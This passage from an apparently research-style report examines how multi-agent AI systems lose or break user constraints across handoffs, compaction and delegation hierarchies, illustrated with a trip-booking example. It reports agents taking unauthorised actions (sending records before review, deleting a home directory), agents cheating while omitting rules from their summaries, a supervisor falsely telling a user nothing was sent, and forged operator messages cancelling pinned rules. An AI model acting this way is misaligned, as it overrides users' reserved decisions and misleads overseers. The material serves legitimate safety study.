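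### Vague wording barely protects a secret

A marker can also stay in the summary but have no effect. The researchers placed the private fact in the handoff and varied only the sentence meant to protect it. They ran each wording 48 times per model and counted how often the next agent revealed the fact to the wrong audience.

| Wording in the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
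| No limit stated | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| States that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose" the fact | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the vague wording, leaks occurred in 73% of GPT-5-mini's runs and half of DeepSeek's, while the last three wordings each stayed below 15% with every model. These figures count only exact phrases and known variants. A second detector that also looked for paraphrases found more leaks, including in 10 of 48 runs for the polite request with GPT-5-mini, but the large drop came at the same point in the sequence of wordings.

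Polite wording did little to weaken the instruction. "Please consider not disclosing" is very mild, yet it worked far better than "use discretion", probably because it names what the agent should not do. The stop label in the blocker experiment by Sun and colleagues did this too. Leaving the private fact out of the handoff worked best, with no leaks in 48 runs on either of the two models tested, which supports giving the booking subagent only the departure time.

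In a control experiment, a single agent read the whole transcript, including the markers, and still leaked in 20 of 48 runs with GPT-5-mini and 11 with DeepSeek. With a handoff that contained the same private fact and an explicit marker, the figures were 2 and 1. This comparison favours the handoff because the researchers wrote it. When models wrote their own handoffs, under various instructions and formats, the next agent leaked in 58 and 42 of 288 runs, respectively. The flagship model leaked only once in 48 runs when it read the transcript directly. The control still shows that passing on everything the user said is not enough to protect a secret, which matters for forks.

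The researchers also tried deleting the private phrases from the handoffs with ordinary code. This stopped every verbatim leak, but in a sample of 130 outputs, two outside annotators agreed that 10 still revealed the secret. One output no longer mentioned that someone had "lost their job" but warned the reader not to share the person's employment status.

#### A list of permitted audiences

The last method attached a list of permitted audiences to each fact and told the agent to share the fact only with those audiences. For the trip, the appointment's list would be empty, and the departure time's list would include the booking site. Leaks fell to 0 of 48 with both main models and 4 of 48 with Qwen3-32B.

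The researchers filled in these lists from their own answer key, so the result doesn't show that an agent could write a correct one. When they reversed the permissions, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 runs, about as often as with no rule. Misspelling the field's name alone caused 23 leaks. Smaller mistakes caused fewer leaks. With 10% of the labels wrong, each main model leaked 4 times, and with 30% wrong, they leaked 11 and 15 times. The agents also did slightly worse at the task because some errors hid facts they needed.

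A correct list did no better than a clear sentence. In the same test, handoffs with an explicit marker in ordinary English led to at most one leak per model. The argument for using a list is that code can check it, as with the requirement manifests described later.

### Which instructions compaction removes

A rule is much harder to preserve through compaction than through a single handoff. In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, conversations of about 100,000 tokens became summaries of several hundred, a 182-fold reduction on average. The researchers studied five types of *side constraints*, which are user instructions about how the agent should work that continue to apply after the message containing them.

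| Type | What it governs | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | Draft emails, but let me send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or pass on | Never write my phone number in a file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Always search the web first |
| Preference | Which of several valid answers it picks | Metric units, not imperial |
| Output | The form of the reply | Bullet points only |

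The researchers added one such instruction to the user's first message, compacted the conversation, and had a model judge whether the summary still stated the instruction. Across eight methods, an average of 17% of the instructions survived, though two of those methods write no summary and kept almost nothing. GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt kept 98% of the instructions in research tasks but 7% in chat. The researchers made each chat by joining about 128 separate conversations on similar topics, so the instruction had little to do with most of what followed. A real user's instruction would usually be more relevant to the rest of the conversation. However, the researchers also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software projects, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them.

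Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much better retention in real use. They took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents, and used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. With a second model as judge, the figure was closer to 75%.

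The loss rate varied widely by kind of constraint. Summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requirements (what to build), 35.9% of process instructions (how to do the work), and 36.8% of scope exclusions (what to leave alone). Feature requirements make up over a third of the 269 constraints and lower the overall loss rate. Without them, it is about 26%.

The 81% and 17% figures differ partly because the two studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues excluded the task itself, while the SWE-chat analysis counted feature requirements, which are close to being the task. Wang and colleagues' judge accepted only stated instructions, while the SWE-chat judge also accepted instructions that the summary clearly implied. The models and conversations also differed, so neither figure is a general rate of loss.

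Both studies found that process instructions did badly, but they define the term differently. Salle and colleagues classify a request to pause for review between phases as a process instruction. The other study classifies the nearest equivalent, waiting for the user's go-ahead before sending anything, as an action constraint. The user's reserved action, "hold the ticket, don't buy it", could therefore fall into either category, and neither had reassuring results.

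In experiments by Wang and colleagues, preferences survived summarization more often on average than the other types tested, though this lead came mostly from the research tasks. Even with the best open-weight setup, only 36% of preferences survived. This is some of the little evidence that bears on soft preferences, but the examples, such as metric units, are simple rules for choosing between equally good answers. None of them required the summary to record how much the user would give up to get what they wanted.

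### Why rules might go first

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model summarising its own work keeps what it needs to continue. They write that constraints are needed "only to continue correctly". A feature requirement specifies what to build next, while an instruction to leave a file alone does not. This explanation fits their results, and Chen (2026) proposes nearly the same one in *Governance Decay*, but neither study tested it by changing how useful a rule was for the next step.

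The experiments support several narrower explanations. Wang and colleagues placed the same instruction at different points in a conversation and found that summaries kept it more often when it came later. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, in conversations with tool use, retention rose from 36% for an instruction in the user's first message to 80% for one in the last. Users often give their rules at the start, so position alone would make rules more likely to be lost. Repeating an instruction also improved retention, with most of the gain in the first ten mentions.

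Repetition may explain part of the SWE-chat pattern too. An agent building a feature mentions it while planning, coding and testing, so the requirement appears many times before compaction. An agent that obeys an instruction to leave a file alone may have no reason to mention the instruction again. If so, a rule would be easier to lose when the agent follows it without trouble, but this is conjecture because nobody has counted the mentions.

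Another possibility is that models treat rules as background and facts as substance. *Facts Without Rules* tested a version of this by changing the label on the same markers from "context" to "instructions". It found no support for the idea that the label determines whether markers survive, since survival changed by at most about 0.07, sometimes up and sometimes down. The test didn't vary whether the next agent needed the marker, so the first explanation remains open.

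Asking the model to keep the user's constraints helps, but summaries still drop most of them. Wang and colleagues changed one summary prompt by adding a sentence that told the model to preserve every lasting constraint. In chat conversations, retention rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B.

Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped rules even though their prompt asked for constraints that should persist. In their second test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.9, because each summary drew on the one before and nothing restored a lost rule. Omissions ranged from 0.5 rules per summary with Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.7 with GPT-5.3-Codex. Some agents had begun cheating before the first summary. The researchers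 point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little incentive to write it down, in which case the cheating would be a cause of the omission.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

Chen gave seven models a rule, some ordinary work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was in context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. In a set of five models, a judge checked whether the summaries included the rule. Some of these summaries came from runs where planted text encouraged leaving it out. The models never broke the rule in the 90 runs where the summary included it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where it was missing.

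Summaries that omit the rule may also differ in other ways, so that comparison alone could mislead. Chen therefore edited a summary by hand for one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary.

Violations rose more for rules that models don't tend to follow unless told. They rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, but by only 6 points for rules such as not revealing a customer's social security number, which models tend to respect without being asked. Chen calls the arbitrary rules "soft", but they are constraints as this report uses the term. One of them banned purchases above $100, and violations of it rose by 43 points. The user's $900 limit is equally arbitrary, since an agent that doesn't have the limit would see nothing wrong with a $950 trip.

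Which model wrote the summary also mattered. Chen paired three models in every combination, one summarising and the other acting, with 15 runs for each pair. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summary, all three acting models broke the rule in 7% to 13% of runs. When GLM-5.1 acted on a summary by DeepSeek-V4, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. A delegation chain also separates these two jobs, so choosing a careful model for the booking subagent gives little protection if a less careful model wrote what it reads.

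The link between dropping a rule and breaking it is weaker in more natural conditions. After compactions in the program-rebuilding test, agents broke rules missing from the latest summary in 0.6% of cases and rules still present in 0.3%. In the SWE-chat sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). Agents broke dropped rules more often in both settings, but Salle and colleagues note that either difference could be due to chance, and they don't claim that dropping a rule caused more violations.

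The two sets of results are compatible because a request to break the rule always came later in Chen's tests, while half of the constraints dropped in the real coding sessions never came up again. Losing an instruction to leave a file alone makes no difference if the agent has no reason to open the file. In the trip example, though, the assistant will almost certainly reach the point where it could pay for a ticket.

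### The trip after a compaction

Suppose the assistant compacts its context after two hours of searching and writes: "User is attending an event next week and can't leave before noon on Thursday. Best train found, $212. Three hotels shortlisted. Next step: book." Everything in the summary is true, and the agent could finish the job from it. But the summary omits four of the user's five wishes, and its last line changes holding a ticket to booking one. The fifth wish, a preference for quiet hotels, was never in the conversation.

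The experiments give some idea of which losses to expect, though none of them used a trip like this one.

| Wish | Nearest thing tested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rail unless it adds over three hours | Simple choice rules, such as metric units | Best-kept type on average, but 36% at most with open-weight models |
| At most $900 | A ban on purchases above $100 | Violations up 43 points after compaction |
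| Hold tickets, do not buy | "Don't act until I tell you to" | Instruction kept in 25 of 100 runs |
| Organisers must not hear of the appointment | Limits on who may receive a fact | Survival score of about 0.8 under a 25-word limit |
| Quiet hotels | Nothing comparable | No evidence, because the user never stated it |

The table's rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked against each other. The $900 budget may be kept more often than the table suggests if the assistant tracks a running total, such as "$592 of $900 spent", because it then needs the number for its next task. The exception for slow trains seems more likely to be dropped. A summary could easily shorten the user's preference to "prefers rail", and the booking subagent might then choose a nine-hour journey that the user would have hated.

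### Keeping rules outside the summary

The software can store the rules separately from the summary and add them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small, 9-billion-parameter model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting instruction into a list, which the software attached to the compacted conversation. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions in the three main settings, and agents followed them in 93% to 96% of test questions, up from about 54% without the list. In the chat conversations, the list captured 90% of the instructions, compared with at most 38% for the improved summary prompt.

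Those results came from instructions that began "For the rest of this session", which makes them easy to recognise. The small model was also told to ignore anything that applied only to the current task, and to discard any instruction that might not still apply if the user moved on to an unrelated question. By that test, "always ask before spending my money" belongs on the list, but "at most $900 for this trip" may not. A version for delegated tasks would need to keep such limits until the task ends.

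The procedure also needs a step for removing old instructions from the list. As described, it only adds new ones and skips duplicates. If the user approved the ticket on Tuesday, "do not buy" would still be on the list on Wednesday, and the assistant would have to work out which message took precedence.

Chen's version, *constraint pinning*, restores the exact wording of a rule after every compaction and checks that it is there. It reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. It also did not make the agents too cautious. With pinned rules, they completed 99% of permitted actions, such as purchases under the limit, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary conversation.

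Simpler methods sometimes work too. In Chen's tests, always keeping the oldest message led to no violations, because that message contained the rule. Rules in the system message were also safe, because the software did not compact it. When the same rules were given as user instructions, there were 50 points more violations after compaction. Users normally give their wishes about a trip as instructions of this kind, often halfway through the conversation.

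Pinning can protect only a rule that someone can quote, as Chen acknowledges, so it can't help with the preference for quiet hotels. Violations also rose from 0% to 17% when a message posing as the system's operator cancelled the pinned rule, and labelling the rule with its true source reduced them only to 10%. A model receives genuine and forged messages in the same stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. A user's approval could be forged in the same way if it reached the assistant as ordinary text.

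Neither experiment included a second agent. Both methods restore rules to the context of the agent that compacted its history, but a new subagent still starts from whatever brief it receives. The assistant could write that brief from the pinned list instead of its summary, so that it would at least have the $900 in its context while writing. It should leave out the rule about the organisers, though, because that rule mentions the appointment.

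## How losses build up along a chain

In the trip example, the assistant passes the user's wishes to the travel subagent, which passes them to the booking subagent. If every handoff can lose something, a longer chain should lose more. How much more depends on whether all handoffs are about equally risky or most of the loss happens at the start.

### Two models of loss

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the simplest model. Let *e* be the share of the user's intent that each handoff loses. One handoff then keeps 1 − e of it, *k* handoffs keep (1 − e)^k, and the share lost is

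1 − (1 − e)^k

If *e* is 0.03, a chain loses 14.1% after five handoffs and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is hypothetical, and the book lists how such losses compound along real chains as one of its open research questions.

One can also read *e* as the chance that a handoff loses one particular wish. The $900 limit would then fail to reach the booking subagent 5.9% of the time. The user stated four wishes, so if losses are independent, the chance of losing at least one is 21.6%. A user with many requirements can therefore lose some of them even in a short chain.

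The economist Oliver Williamson used the same arithmetic for firms in his 1967 model of control loss. In the model, each layer of management carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intends. These fractions multiply, so extra layers eventually cost a growing firm more than they add. Employees may also have goals of their own, whereas Darapaneni and colleagues assume that AI agents have none. They attribute the loss to incomplete instructions, information that reaches the agent but not the principal, and actions the principal can't observe.

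The formula assumes that every handoff carries the same risk, that losses at different handoffs are independent, and that nothing lost is recovered. Equal risk is doubtful because the first handoff is a different task from the rest. The first agent reads a conversation in the user's own words and decides what to write down. Later agents start from a written brief and can often pass much of it on unchanged, which models do well. The results of Zeng's copying test imply a loss of under 0.5% per handoff for a strong model and 3% to 8% for a very small one.

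Suppose instead that a chain loses 10% at the first handoff and 1% at each later one.

| Handoffs | Loss if each handoff loses 3% | Loss if the first loses 10% and the rest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 17.8% |

The two models predict almost the same total loss after five handoffs. Telling them apart reliably from the end of the chain alone would take about 28,000 runs, compared with about 200 at ten handoffs. A single total from a short chain can't show which model is right, because both can fit it. A loss of 10.9% after two handoffs could be 10% and then 1%, or 5.6% twice. Claude Code's default limit is three layers of subagents, so a test of a realistic chain has to check the message after each handoff.

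The difference affects where a designer should put the effort. If the first handoff were perfect, the loss after five handoffs would fall from 14.1% to 11.5% in the equal-risk model, but from 13.5% to 3.9% in the front-loaded one.

Losses from repeated compaction seem to be heaviest at the start. In the program-rebuilding test by Salle and colleagues, the first summary lost almost as many rules as the next nine combined. If each later summary had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first did, almost none would have survived to the tenth. However, the test measured compaction, not delegation, and the runs that lasted for ten summaries may differ from those that ended sooner.

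### Telephone games

The first studies of long chains of language models copied the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) sent 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, telling the model at each step to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. They tracked how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were. Texts that started out very different on these measures tended to converge, and looser instructions strengthened this effect.

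Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news item started as a report of a lorry driver fined after a load of slabs wrote off a passing car. By the end, it had become a report of a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after colliding with a rock.

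When the model's word choices were almost free of randomness, accuracy in an English–French chain fell slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. This is probably because such a model soon reaches a wording that further translation doesn't change. Stricter instructions against adding or omitting details also reduced the loss.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 simulations of human social behaviour, objects that instructions like these shaped the results. Its researchers reran five well-known experiments under stricter design rules, and the decay of messages in the telephone game was among the effects that vanished or reversed. They argue that an agent told only to paraphrase doesn't absorb and retell a message as a person would.

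That is a serious objection to using these chains as evidence about human gossip. It matters less for delegation, where the instructions are part of the system a developer builds, and it is useful to know how they affect the loss. But it means nobody can apply a loss rate from a telephone game to a travel booking. These games also had no user whose wishes an agent was supposed to carry out.

### What a later agent can guess

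Suppose the brief for the booking subagent omits the user's $900 limit. The subagent may still choose a cheap train, which is a good guess because most travellers like cheap trains. But it would have had no reason to act differently with the same brief if the limit had been $2,000. This is a case of the *data processing inequality* from information theory. An agent that sees only the brief cannot know more about the user's wishes than the brief reveals, however capable it is.

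To recover a missing preference, the agent needs another source, such as the user, the original conversation or a standing instruction file. One defence that Xu and colleagues tested works by going back to the user's request (covered in a later section).

Without such a source, agents guess best at wishes that most people share. In Chen's compaction tests, models usually protected social security numbers even after losing the rule about them, but they often broke arbitrary company rules. A booking subagent might likewise guess that the user wants a cheap fare, but it has no way to guess that the organisers must not hear about a medical appointment.

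Another source also helps only if the agent consults it. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) studies failures between agents in several simulated workplaces. In one, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question, and the assistant passes it to a specialist agent that can read confidential records. The handoff doesn't mention what the employee is allowed to see, but the specialist has a channel for asking. In 90 runs with ten models, specialists used the channel in only six, and never to ask about permissions.

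The specialists made 73 disclosures of restricted information. The assistant could have stopped these before they reached the employee, but it stopped only 3, so restricted information reached the employee in 70 of those 90 runs. The researchers deliberately chose risky conditions, including an instruction that favoured complete answers, so this rate is not an estimate for ordinary workplaces, but it shows that agents can fail to use a channel for checking permissions.

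### Deeper hierarchies break more limits

MasDrift, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, is the largest test of how a system's structure affects whether agents keep to the user's limits. Its 600 office tasks cover eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. Each task combines work the user wants done with about three actions the user has reserved, and the agents have tools for both. For example, an agent asked to draft a referral letter also has a tool that could fax it. The tasks include no attacks or planted misleading text, so any breach comes from agents doing ordinary work.

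The researchers ran the tasks in nine structures: a single agent, four networks of peers that could pass work to each other, and four hierarchies in which supervisors briefed the agents below them. The hierarchies had one to three levels of supervisors above the workers. Five model configurations each used a single model throughout, and a sixth combined a strong model with a weak one. The table covers five of the structures and shows results without any defence, averaged over the five single-model configurations. A judge model decided whether a handoff had weakened or dropped the user's constraint.

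| Structure | Agents | Tool calls per run | Constraint lost | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 6 | Not applicable | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Eight peers | 8 | 10 | 9.9% | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 15 | 14.7% | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 7 | 33 | 10.4% | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 15 | 69 | 12.9% | 19.8% | 98.6% |

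Deeper hierarchies of agents completed more tasks but took far more unauthorised actions. Most of the gain in completion came with the second level. Adding a third raised the rate of unauthorised actions by 8.1 percentage points and barely increased completion. The number of agents alone can't explain the rise, since eight agents working as peers took unauthorised actions about as rarely as a single agent.

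Loss of the constraint did not rise with depth, although the compounding formula predicts that it would. Across all the multi-agent structures and six configurations, 88% of the losses that the judge located happened at the first handoff. Even with three levels of supervisors, the share was 72%. If three handoffs in a row carried equal risk, only about a third to two-fifths of the losses would happen at the first, so this result favours the front-loaded model.

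The losses happened even though supervisors had to write their briefs under fixed headings, including one for the limits of the user's authorisation. At three levels, GPT-5.6 Sol lost the constraint in 50.5% of runs.

The 88% is less general than it looks, because about three-quarters of the located losses come from runs led by GPT-5.6 Sol. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 53% of losses came at the first handoff and 45% at the second. The paper counts 733 losses for Qwen3.7 Plus, although that model's reported loss rate of about 1% would give around 55. Leaving Qwen out lowers the overall share only to 87%. The paper numbers the handoffs in the order they happen, so the second may be another brief from the same supervisor rather than a step further down the chain.

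### Why breaches rise when losses do not

Xu and colleagues explain the rise in breaches by the larger number of agents in a deeper hierarchy. Each may be working from a brief that already lacks the limit, so there are more chances for one of them to breach it. Their figures for tool calls partly support this. Unauthorised calls rose from about 5 per thousand tool calls with one level of supervisors to 11 with two, and stayed at 11 with three, so from two levels to three, breaches rose in proportion to the number of calls. They don't attribute the effect to depth alone, because the numbers of agents, handoffs and tool calls all increased with it.

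However, lost constraints can't account for most of the breaches. With three levels, Qwen3.7 Plus took unauthorised actions in 33.5% of tasks but lost the constraint in only 1.3%. Across the four models other than Sol, the judge detected no loss in at least 85% of the tasks with a breach. In a comparison with human labels, the judge missed about one loss in six, which is far too few to explain the remaining breaches.

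Many agents therefore seem to have received the user's limit and overstepped it anyway. The prompts may have contributed. They told workers in the hierarchies to stay within the brief, but also to use every relevant tool and not to stop after one partial lookup. The peers had no such instruction about tools, so comparing them with the hierarchies doesn't isolate the effect of structure.

In the trip example, a brief that includes "do not buy" may still not prevent an early purchase. Each extra subagent that can pay for a ticket adds to the risk that one of them will buy too early, even if every handoff preserves the instruction.

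### A strong lead with weaker workers

The sixth configuration used GPT-5.6 Sol as the top supervisor and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano for every agent below it. The table shows averages over all four hierarchies.

| Top supervisor | Agents below | Constraint lost | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9% | 24.9% |
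| GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7% | 9.4% |

The mixed team, in which Sol supervised Nano subagents, overstepped far more often than either model did when it filled every role. Sol often left the limit out of its briefs, but Sol subagents rarely took the reserved action anyway. Nano preserved the limit much better as a supervisor but was less cautious as a subagent.

This is also some evidence that losing the constraint matters. Nano's rate of unauthorised actions more than doubled under a lead that lost the constraint about half the time. Sol's briefs may have differed from Nano's in other ways, so the loss might not explain the whole increase. In peer networks, the same two models lost the constraint in over 40% of runs but took unauthorised actions in at most 0.3%, perhaps because the first peer had the user's request and could do much of the work itself.

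Pairing an expensive planner with cheap workers saves money, and Nous Research recommends it. A developer who tested Sol in every role would see a 1.0% rate of unauthorised actions and might reasonably conclude that the system was safe. Replacing the workers with a cheaper model would then expose losses that were already occurring.

In one run of the mixed team, a user wanted a child's immunisation record prepared for a school, with a nurse to review it before anything left the clinic. Sol included this condition in its briefs to the two supervisors below it. One supervisor then passed empty messages to its workers. The workers could still tell what the task was, but not that a nurse had to review the record, and the record went to the school twice. The other supervisor stopped at the draft. In its final answer, Sol told the user that nothing had been sent.

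The loss in this run happened at the second step, so a perfect first brief would not have prevented it. The workers could infer the goal from the rest of the task, but not the part about the nurse.

Xu and colleagues connect their results to an incident in July 2026. Citing press reports, they write that a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. They say OpenAI confirmed the behaviour and traced it to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

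A subagent in that case acted far outside the request, but the account doesn't show that a handoff lost the user's limit. The brief may have named the right directory, and the subagent may have made a mistake. The explanation attributed to OpenAI is about access, and a subagent restricted to the project directory could not have deleted anything outside it, whatever its brief contained.

### Different parts of a message fail at different steps

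Both simple models treat the user's intent as one quantity, but in the handoff study by Ma and colleagues, parts of a single message went wrong at different points. In the study, a finance manager says in a meeting that they personally lean towards giving a customer an 18% discount, which only a pricing committee can approve. Nobody has asked the committee yet. One agent summarizes the meeting transcript. Other agents, which never see the transcript, produce a customer record, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. A sales agent then decides whether to send the email.

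The researchers ran this 150 times across ten models, and a judge model checked each document for errors.

| Error | First summary | First customer record | Final email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates how tentative the manager's support was | 93.8% | 54.9% | 36.0% |
| Misstates whether anyone has decided | 2.1% | 28.7% | 25.0% |
| Misstates what the discount covers | 0% | 3.3% | 3.0% |

Almost every first summary dropped the manager's hedge, but nearly all of them still reported the decision correctly. When the decision was misreported, the mistake usually first appeared at the next step, when an agent filled in the customer record. The record's status field had four options, none of which meant that one manager was leaning towards the discount, and the note beside it could hold only 200 characters. A booking form with only "requested" and "approved" as options would cause the same problem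 for a user who likes a train but hasn't agreed to buy the ticket.

Adding more fields to the record did not help in this test. Emails with a false status reached the customer in 12 of 30 runs with the richer record and 9 of 30 with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that agents may take a filled-in approval field to mean that somebody has done the review.

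Losing a hedge could also distort a soft preference, because the hedge shows how strong the preference is. If a user "would probably rather take the train", the first brief might mention the train but leave out "probably". The study is only an analogy here, because it concerned a manager's support for a discount, not a user's preference.

Later documents misstated the manager's support less often than the first summary did, probably because the agents writing them could see that nobody had approved the discount. These agents had never seen the transcript, so they could not have recovered the manager's hedge from it. In 89% of runs, at least one document noted that approval was missing or that nobody had submitted the request, and in 71% the finance-review agent, which handles approval requests, became involved.

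These extra sources let the agents repair some of the damage, and the compounding formula rules out such repair. An error about the decision or the submission appeared in 96 runs, and in 60 of those runs the agents caught it before it reached the customer. In 35 of those 60, the sales agent's decision about sending the email stopped the error.

A second source can also make things worse if an agent resolves disagreements badly. In 50 runs, the customer record and the summary contradicted each other. The agent combining them chose the version that committed the company further in 41 cases and the more cautious version in 9, and it never flagged the contradiction. In 38 of the 150 runs, the customer received an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or only submitted it for approval.

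### Adding up across branches

A system can also break a limit without a long chain, when several agents each use part of the same allowance. Ma and colleagues tested this with five service agents that dealt with the same customer one after another. Each agent could pay up to $20 in compensation without approval, but company policy capped the total at $40 per customer per quarter. In 47 of 60 runs, the payments added up to more than the cap, even though each was within the agent's own limit.

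The simulated customer was trying to collect as much as possible, and no software enforced the cap, so the rate is probably higher than in an ordinary case. In 69% of the runs that went over the cap, the agent that crossed it already had the earlier payments in its context. But the cap was in a handbook that agents had to search for, and the agent that crossed it acknowledged the cap in only one of those runs. A booking subagent on the trip could be in the same position. Even if its brief includes the $592 the assistant has already committed, the subagent also needs the $900 limit to know when to stop.

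## What a preference summary should contain

A *preference summary* is a short statement of the user's relevant wishes, written for the next agent to read. Among summaries of a given length, the best is the one that leaves the user with the smallest expected loss when the subagent acts on it. If θ stands for the user's wishes, *z* for the summary and a(*z*) for what the subagent does after reading it, the orchestrator should choose the *z* that minimises

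E[loss(θ, a(*z*))]

Here the loss is how much worse off the user is than if the subagent had known everything, and E is the average over the situations the subagent might face.

A summary can do well by this standard without resembling what the user said. Suppose the user wants to spend at most $900 on a trip, and the assistant has set aside $380 of that for the hotel. The user never said "spend at most $520 on tickets", but the booking subagent can follow that instruction. It couldn't apply the $900 limit without knowing the price of the hotel. A summary can also closely resemble the user's words and still contain a serious error, such as a missing "not" in "do not buy".

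Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, build the same idea into a formal model of how people talk to artificial agents. In their model, the speaker chooses words to improve what the listener does, whereas in older models the speaker chooses words to give the listener accurate beliefs. *POPI* (2025) describes a way to train for this, by rewarding the model that writes a user's preference summary according to how well a second model performs with it. The summaries became more compact, probably because content that didn't help the second model added no reward. A rule that matters in one task out of a thousand would also add very little reward, so this kind of training might remove it.

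### What each wish is worth to the booking subagent

To compare wishes, an orchestrator can estimate the chance that each one bears on the subtask, the chance that the subagent would guess wrong without being told, and the loss from a wrong guess. Multiplying these gives the value of including the wish. The numbers below are illustrative, with losses on a scale where 100 is the worst outcome.

| Wish | Chance it bears on the subtask | Chance of a wrong guess | Loss if wrong | Value |
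|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before buying | 1.0 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 |
| Organisers must not hear of the medical appointment | 0.2 | 0.7 | 100 | 14 |
| Spending limit | 1.0 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 |
| Rail unless it adds over three hours | 0.9 | 0.5 | 20 | 9 |
| Quiet hotels | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The need for the user's approval comes first because it applies to every booking, a subagent told to book a ticket will often buy it without asking, and the user may not get the money back. The spending limit also applies to every booking, but many subagents would choose a fairly cheap ticket anyway. The preference for quiet hotels is irrelevant to an agent that only books tickets, though it could come near the top of a brief for a hotel subagent.

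Approval would still rank first if its true value were only a quarter of the estimate. The next two items are so close that raising the chance of a wrong guess about the budget from 0.3 to 0.4 would swap their order. Nobody can estimate such chances to within 0.1, so the method is better at finding the one or two preferences a brief must include than at ranking the rest.

UT Austin's course slides *Sequential subagents* already use similar arithmetic to decide whether to start a subagent at all, multiplying the chance that a second agent finds something new by the loss from missing it. The slides teach students to write a brief with four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. A ban on buying would fit under boundaries, but none of the fields covers which of several acceptable tickets the user would prefer.

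### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The table lists the value of each wish as if the others had no effect on it. Suppose that trains on this route usually cost more than flights. If the brief mentions the preference for rail but not the budget, the chance that the subagent exceeds the budget might rise from 0.3 to 0.6. With neither wish in the brief, the expected loss from the two is 12 + 9 = 21. With only the rail preference, it is 0.6 × 40 = 24, so adding a true statement about the user has increased the expected loss. Once the budget is in the brief, adding the rail preference reduces the expected loss by the full 9.

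Approval has the opposite effect on the other wishes. If the user sees every ticket before the purchase, they can reject one that is too expensive, and the mistake wastes only a search. The loss might then fall from 40 to 5, which lowers the value of stating the limit from 12 to 1.5.

The definition at the start of this section covers both cases because it values each summary as a whole. Five wishes allow only 32 combinations, so an orchestrator could in principle compare them all. A method that takes less computation is to pick the most valuable wish, then revalue the others given that the brief already includes it.

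The disclosure rule needs separate treatment because stating it reveals the medical appointment. Its value of 14 assumes that the booking subagent already knows about the appointment. If the subagent doesn't know, leaving the rule out loses nothing, while including it would give the user an expected loss of about 0.2 × 0.04 × 100 = 0.8. This assumes the subagent would leak as often as GPT-5-mini did in the earlier disclosure experiment when told not to (2 of 48 runs).

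The arithmetic could also push a constraint out of a short brief to make room for soft preferences. Several minor preferences might together be valued more highly than the spending limit, for example, although the user never agreed to trade the limit for anything. It would be safer to include the relevant constraints and reserved actions first, then use the valuation to choose which soft preferences to add in the remaining space.

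### Why not pass on everything?

The trip involves only five wishes, and four of them would fit in a short paragraph. An assistant that has known someone for a year might have hundreds on record. There is evidence that passing on every wish with a positive value would be a mistake, even when there is room and everything in the profile is true, although the table's logic supports doing so.

Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptArena*, invented ten users with twelve preferences each, such as walking rather than driving, a favourite brand or a particular phone. Agents then attempted 480 tasks on copies of a shop, a map site and a discussion forum. The instructions left out the preference that determined the right answer. For example, one task asked for a waterproof case for "my phone" without naming the model. The table shows success rates for three of the six models tested, grouped by the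 information they received about the user.

| Model | Nothing | Profile reconstructed from past behaviour | Full profile | Only what the task needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 7.7% | 17.7% | 68.3% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 14.2% | 51.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen-3-VL-32B | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.2% | 40.8% |

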